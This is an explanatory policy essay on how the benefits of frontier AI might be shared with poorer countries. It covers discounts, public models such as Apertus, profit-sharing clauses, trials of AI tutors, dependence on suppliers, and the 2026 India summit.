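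Governments could test whether they can enforce a halt before they rely on one. They could ask a few companies to hide a training run among ordinary work in a large data centre, and see whether inspectors find it. If inspectors found nearly all the hidden runs and raised few false alarms, a verified halt would look practical. If they missed half, companies that obeyed would have reason to fear that others were cheating. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools of this kind, and groups that want an immediate moratorium would need them too.

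## Can the benefits be shared without giving out the models?

A developer can share some of the benefits of a frontier model while keeping its weights private. For example, it can let a hospital use the model at a discount or pay part of its profits into a fund for poorer countries. Governments can pay for a public model and offer it to everyone. These are forms of benefit-sharing, which passes the gains from advanced AI to people and countries that do not build it.

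Money can help someone without electricity, but most other kinds of sharing reach that person only through a clinic, school or public office that uses AI well. Most of the schemes also depend on a supplier or government that can change its mind.

### Who pays and who is in control?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, lists three things that countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, and money. In practice, there are five main schemes for sharing them.

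| Scheme | Who usually pays | Who controls it | What can reach someone who uses no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted or free accounts | The developer or a donor | The developer | Better service from a clinic or charity with an account |
| Supervised use of a restricted model | The developer or a government | The developer, sometimes with a government | Protection, such as repaired hospital software |
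| Shared computing power and training | Governments and donors | Whoever allots the computing time | Services that local engineers build |
| A public model | Taxpayers | Public institutions | Public services that run on the model |
| A share of AI profits | AI companies | Whoever runs the fund | Cash, medicine or schooling |

The first four schemes need working infrastructure. One study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of urban residents in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. If a developer gave everyone in those rural areas a free account, only about one in eight could use it.

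Resources for building AI also depend on one another. A university with donated chips needs engineers who can use them, and those engineers may leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there. If a donor pays for chips but not for salaries, the chips may go unused.

### The Oxford framework

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, has tried to combine wider access with limits on dangerous AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". It has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

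*The Windfall Clause* (2019) was an early proposal for the first pillar. A company that signed the clause would promise to donate profits that it could earn only through an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. Companies may find this easier to promise before anyone knows which of them will make the breakthrough.

Suppose a clause required a company to give away 20% of its annual profits above $500 billion. A company with profits of $100 billion would give nothing, and one with profits of $700 billion would give $40 billion. Divided equally among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, that would be about $57 each per year. That is a meaningful sum for someone with almost no income, but it would arrive only if an AI company became far more profitable than any business today, and it would not help people whom AI harmed before then.

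The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues for giving people a chance to benefit from the start, so that inequality is less likely to grow. The second pillar does more to give people that chance. Governments could pool computing power, as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, and let researchers in poorer countries apply to use it. They could also pay for training and for jobs that keep engineers in their home countries.

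The third pillar distinguishes the Oxford framework from ordinary development aid. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and also inspects nuclear sites. An AI agreement could similarly give useful systems to countries that accept safety rules.

The second and third pillars can conflict. The chips and skills that let a laboratory in Nairobi adapt a model to give medical advice in Swahili would also let it remove the model's safeguards. Sharing defensive applications of AI, which can strengthen cybersecurity or detect new pandemics, avoids most of this problem. In their summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that such applications probably carry fewer risks than general access. These applications may also do the most for people who never use AI.

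### From national models to supervised use

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) considers what is feasible for the "Global AI Majority", its term for people in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia, and parts of Eastern Europe. The options range from building a national model to supervised use of someone else's.

A national model gives a country the most control, but few countries could afford to build one at the frontier. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. That leaves about 5% for the rest of the world, including India, Japan and all of Africa. The paper concludes that even mid-sized economies probably can't build frontier models alone.

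Several countries could build an advanced AI system together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or acquire advanced systems and distribute them to people underserved by the market. Its experts could also use the systems to repair critical infrastructure and study new threats. The members would have to agree on who gets access first, which could be very hard.

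Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, suggest a more modest start, in which the G7, a group of rich democracies, sets up a shared computing cluster for public-interest research. The members would attempt joint frontier models only after they had learned to work together. The paper also calls for public money for smaller models with particular uses, such as health or education, because large general-purpose models are expensive and often suit public services poorly. For example, a rural clinic could benefit more from a small model that does one job well in Hausa than from a share in a frontier project.

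Supervised use is far less risky than giving out the model, but it leaves the developer with nearly all the control. The model stays on the developer's computers, so a foreign hospital could get many of its benefits without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards.

*Voice and Access in AI* recommends three ways to make such arrangements acceptable both to countries that have the models and to those that want them. The arrangements should serve the interests of both groups, give the countries that want access a say in decisions, and provide assurance that wider access is safe. Early-access programmes for cyber defenders provide some of that assurance, but they give those without the models little say, since the developer chooses the members.

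### Public AI and the Swiss model

Someone has to run a model before most people can benefit from it, even if anyone can download the weights. In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for "public AI", in which publicly accountable institutions pay for models, run them and keep them available. They compare it to roads, libraries and water supplies. Some of them work for groups that promote public AI, so they have a stake in the idea.

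Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most developed examples. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site, its two main sizes have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training text covered more than 1,000 languages. The developers publish the training data and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can examine choices that most open-weight developers keep secret.

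Apertus's developers describe it as competitive with the best open models of its size, but it isn't a frontier model. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that people have found practical uses for it, but that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive.

People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, or roughly 330,000 times a month. Tan and colleagues found that Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had about six million downloads a month in early 2026, about 18 times as many. Download counts don't measure how many people benefit, because one engineer may download a model a hundred times for testing and a single download can run a service for a whole city.

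Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* explains that the model's developers designed it as a base for other services, not as a Swiss ChatGPT. In the canton of Ticino, an adapted version does in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. If an office uses such a tool to translate public notices, a resident who has never been online can read them in her own language.

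Anyone can also try Apertus through Public AI, a non-profit that runs public models on computers lent by its partners, including Intel and Amazon's cloud business. Taxpayers and universities paid for the model, but free public access depends partly on large American companies. If Amazon withdrew, other partners could take over some of the work, and the weights would remain available.

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, gives a clearer idea of the cost of catching up. Tan and colleagues report that it has access to more than 10 million hours of computing on specialised chips across four public supercomputers. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would be worth over $20 million, not counting salaries and data. They call the quality of Europe's public models so far "unremarkable" compared with leading open-weight families such as Qwen and Kimi. One reason is that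 European countries split their computing power among many national-language models.

Critics of public AI expect governments to run it slowly and let special interests take it over. Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that governments could direct money they already spend on AI towards public models. This is a fair answer to the claim that public projects always fail, but it doesn't show that Apertus will keep up with companies that spend far more.

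Keeping a model safe after release also costs money. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded organisations can't keep testing and monitoring them. A public model could be safer for Swahili speakers than the small open-weight models that now fail them, but only if somebody pays for Swahili testing after launch.

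### Discounts, subsidies and free accounts

Netflix and Microsoft charge less in some poorer countries because they earn more by selling cheaply than by selling almost nothing. Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that no leading AI developer did the same. OpenAI started to in August 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5. Anthropic announced discounts of up to 75% for non-profits in December 2025.

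Deep discounts are harder to offer for AI than for films, because each answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. Customers in rich countries might also disguise their location to get the lower price. Even a 75% discount leaves a bill, which matters to a group with no technology budget.

Governments can subsidise access too. International donors already do this for vaccines through Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy them. For AI, the sums have been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million, as financing rather than grants, for countries to buy American AI. That would cover a $20-a-month subscription for about 33,000 people for one year. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced a larger programme of about $100 million for AI and development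 in Africa.

Announcements of this kind usually include the amount of money or the size of the discount, but much less information about how many clinics used the service a year later or whether patients were better off.

The case for a subsidy is better where the market has little reason to act, as with a medical assistant in a language that few paying customers speak. Some economists might consider subsidies unnecessary because the market is already spreading AI. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, and that prices for advanced models are falling quickly. If a developer would have cut its price next year anyway, a subsidy gives people access one year earlier.

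### Does access bring benefit? The tutor trials

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested what happens when people get access to AI tutors. The trials are useful evidence for anyone who plans to share AI with schools or clinics, although a tutor isn't itself a safety benefit. All three measured results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary.

In Sierra Leone, where few people use AI, teachers used Google's Gemini tutor with their classes for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. With the tutor, a student in the middle of the class would score higher than about 60% of comparable students without it. However, Google was reporting on its own product, and eight weeks is too short to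 show whether the gains last.

Stronger students gained the most. If the stronger half of a class gained 0.36 and the weaker half 0.16, the average gain would still be 0.26, but the gap between the two halves would grow by 0.20. A programme meant to help the students furthest behind would need to report their results separately.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, although it was a click away, so a donor who judged the programme by its number of accounts would have overestimated its benefit.

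An AI tutor seems to have done harm at an American university. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves, but lower grades alone don't establish the cause.

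The trials differed in the students' ages, the subjects, the tutors and the countries, so they can't show that teachers made the difference in Sierra Leone. In a better test, similar schools would all get the same tutor, with teachers leading its use in half of them and students free to use or ignore it in the rest. Until someone runs that test, a donor would be sensible to pay for teachers' time as well as accounts, and to measure learning before expanding.

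### Depending on a supplier

A shared service can make people dependent on whoever supplies it. The American export directive of June 2026 cut off paying customers abroad, so a hospital abroad with a free account would have little reason to expect to keep its access. Suppliers can also withdraw access for commercial reasons. According to Tan and colleagues, Alibaba ended free access to its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026.

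Suppliers can also use access to put pressure on a country. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could demand policy changes in return for AI, which would defeat the purpose for a country that wanted more independence. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a related dependence, in which countries have to adopt systems designed for very different societies. Such systems may be unsuitable even if they are cheap.

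Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to guarantee access, partly through continuity clauses that keep a service running when the supplier wants to stop. Suppose a hospital needs eight months to move its records assistant to another model. If the supplier leaves after one month's notice, the hospital goes seven months without the assistant. A clause requiring twelve months' notice would give the hospital time to switch.

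A contract can't protect the hospital from a government order to the supplier, though, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as a public or open-weight model it has already tested, even a less capable one. It also needs staff who remember how to work without AI. With these precautions, a few years of good service may be well worth having, even if the service eventually ends.

Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) propose a legal right to AI access in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*. They argue that developers trained their models on knowledge the public produced, so the results should be available to everyone, as books are in a public library. They point out that the EU's AI Act puts duties on companies but doesn't guarantee citizens access. A legal right would help a European whom a company refused to serve, but it would do little for someone in a country without the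 money or electricity to provide access.

### Promises and faster development

Past promises to share have often disappointed poorer countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives two examples. Countries that provided genetic material for medical research have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. Most poorer countries also remain far behind in using space technology, even though the United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI sharing to disappoint poorer countries too if the United States and China treat it mainly as a way to win allies.

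They suggest that countries with bargaining power could demand better terms. India was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, so the company had a lot to lose there. Malawi couldn't apply the same pressure alone, but a group of African countries that bought AI together might. An agreement would be easier to enforce if it named an amount, a date and a court, since a company can claim to have kept a promise to "benefit humanity" whatever it does.

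Companies can also use the promise of shared benefits to justify building more powerful models faster. OpenAI's charter puts "broadly distributed benefits" first among its principles, and Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. A developer that says a slowdown would hurt the poor would be using people who have received very little from AI to argue for taking more risk on their behalf.

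Supporters of benefit-sharing reply that it could slow the race. A country has less reason to cut corners to be first if it expects a share of the gains whoever builds the best model. This is plausible for a country that trusts the agreement, but the record of benefit-sharing in medicine and space gives countries little reason to trust it.

What a developer shares now should show whether its plans to share benefits are sincere or just excuses. Existing models can translate, tutor and find software flaws, so a company could fund their use in poorer countries this year. If it plans to share nothing until its next model succeeds, people without access bear the risk first and may get the benefits later.

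### The India summit and the United Nations

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series of global AI summits to take place in a Global Majority country. Two months earlier, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had proposed four things for governments to agree on there:

- a shared public infrastructure of models, data and computing credits, based on India's experience with public digital payments
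- a review, led by experts from these countries, of the good and harm that AI does there after its release
- licensing rules that make proprietary models easier to use, as patent pools have done for medicines
- coalitions of countries with the same practical needs, such as computing power or training

The second proposal would do the most for people who don't use AI, because it would record harms that developers' tests tend to miss, such as biometric surveillance.

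The summit produced the New Delhi declaration, whose commitments are voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* notes that no mechanism tracks whether anyone keeps them. It also criticises the summits for giving civil society only a limited role in setting agendas and deciding outcomes. Switzerland will host the next summit, and the article warns that the needs of poorer countries could drop off the agenda.

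A more concrete result was the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which researchers launched at the summit on 20 February. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, presented it as a response to the small part Global South organisations play in AI safety. The network could help find failures that testers in California overlook, but it doesn't supply models or computing power.

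The United Nations' scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance both give poorer countries a place in the discussion, but neither is responsible for providing AI services. According to Third World Network, two civil society coalitions asked the Dialogue for a global facility for public computing, with a central hub and a network of research centres that researchers from developing countries could use. They pointed out that even open-source models often run on infrastructure that a few corporations control.

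Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* asks for a permanent mechanism that would commission regional research and tests in more languages, then check whether the findings had changed the UN's conclusions. This would cost much less than a global computing facility. Either would need a budget, an organisation to run it and a date by which the first researchers could apply.
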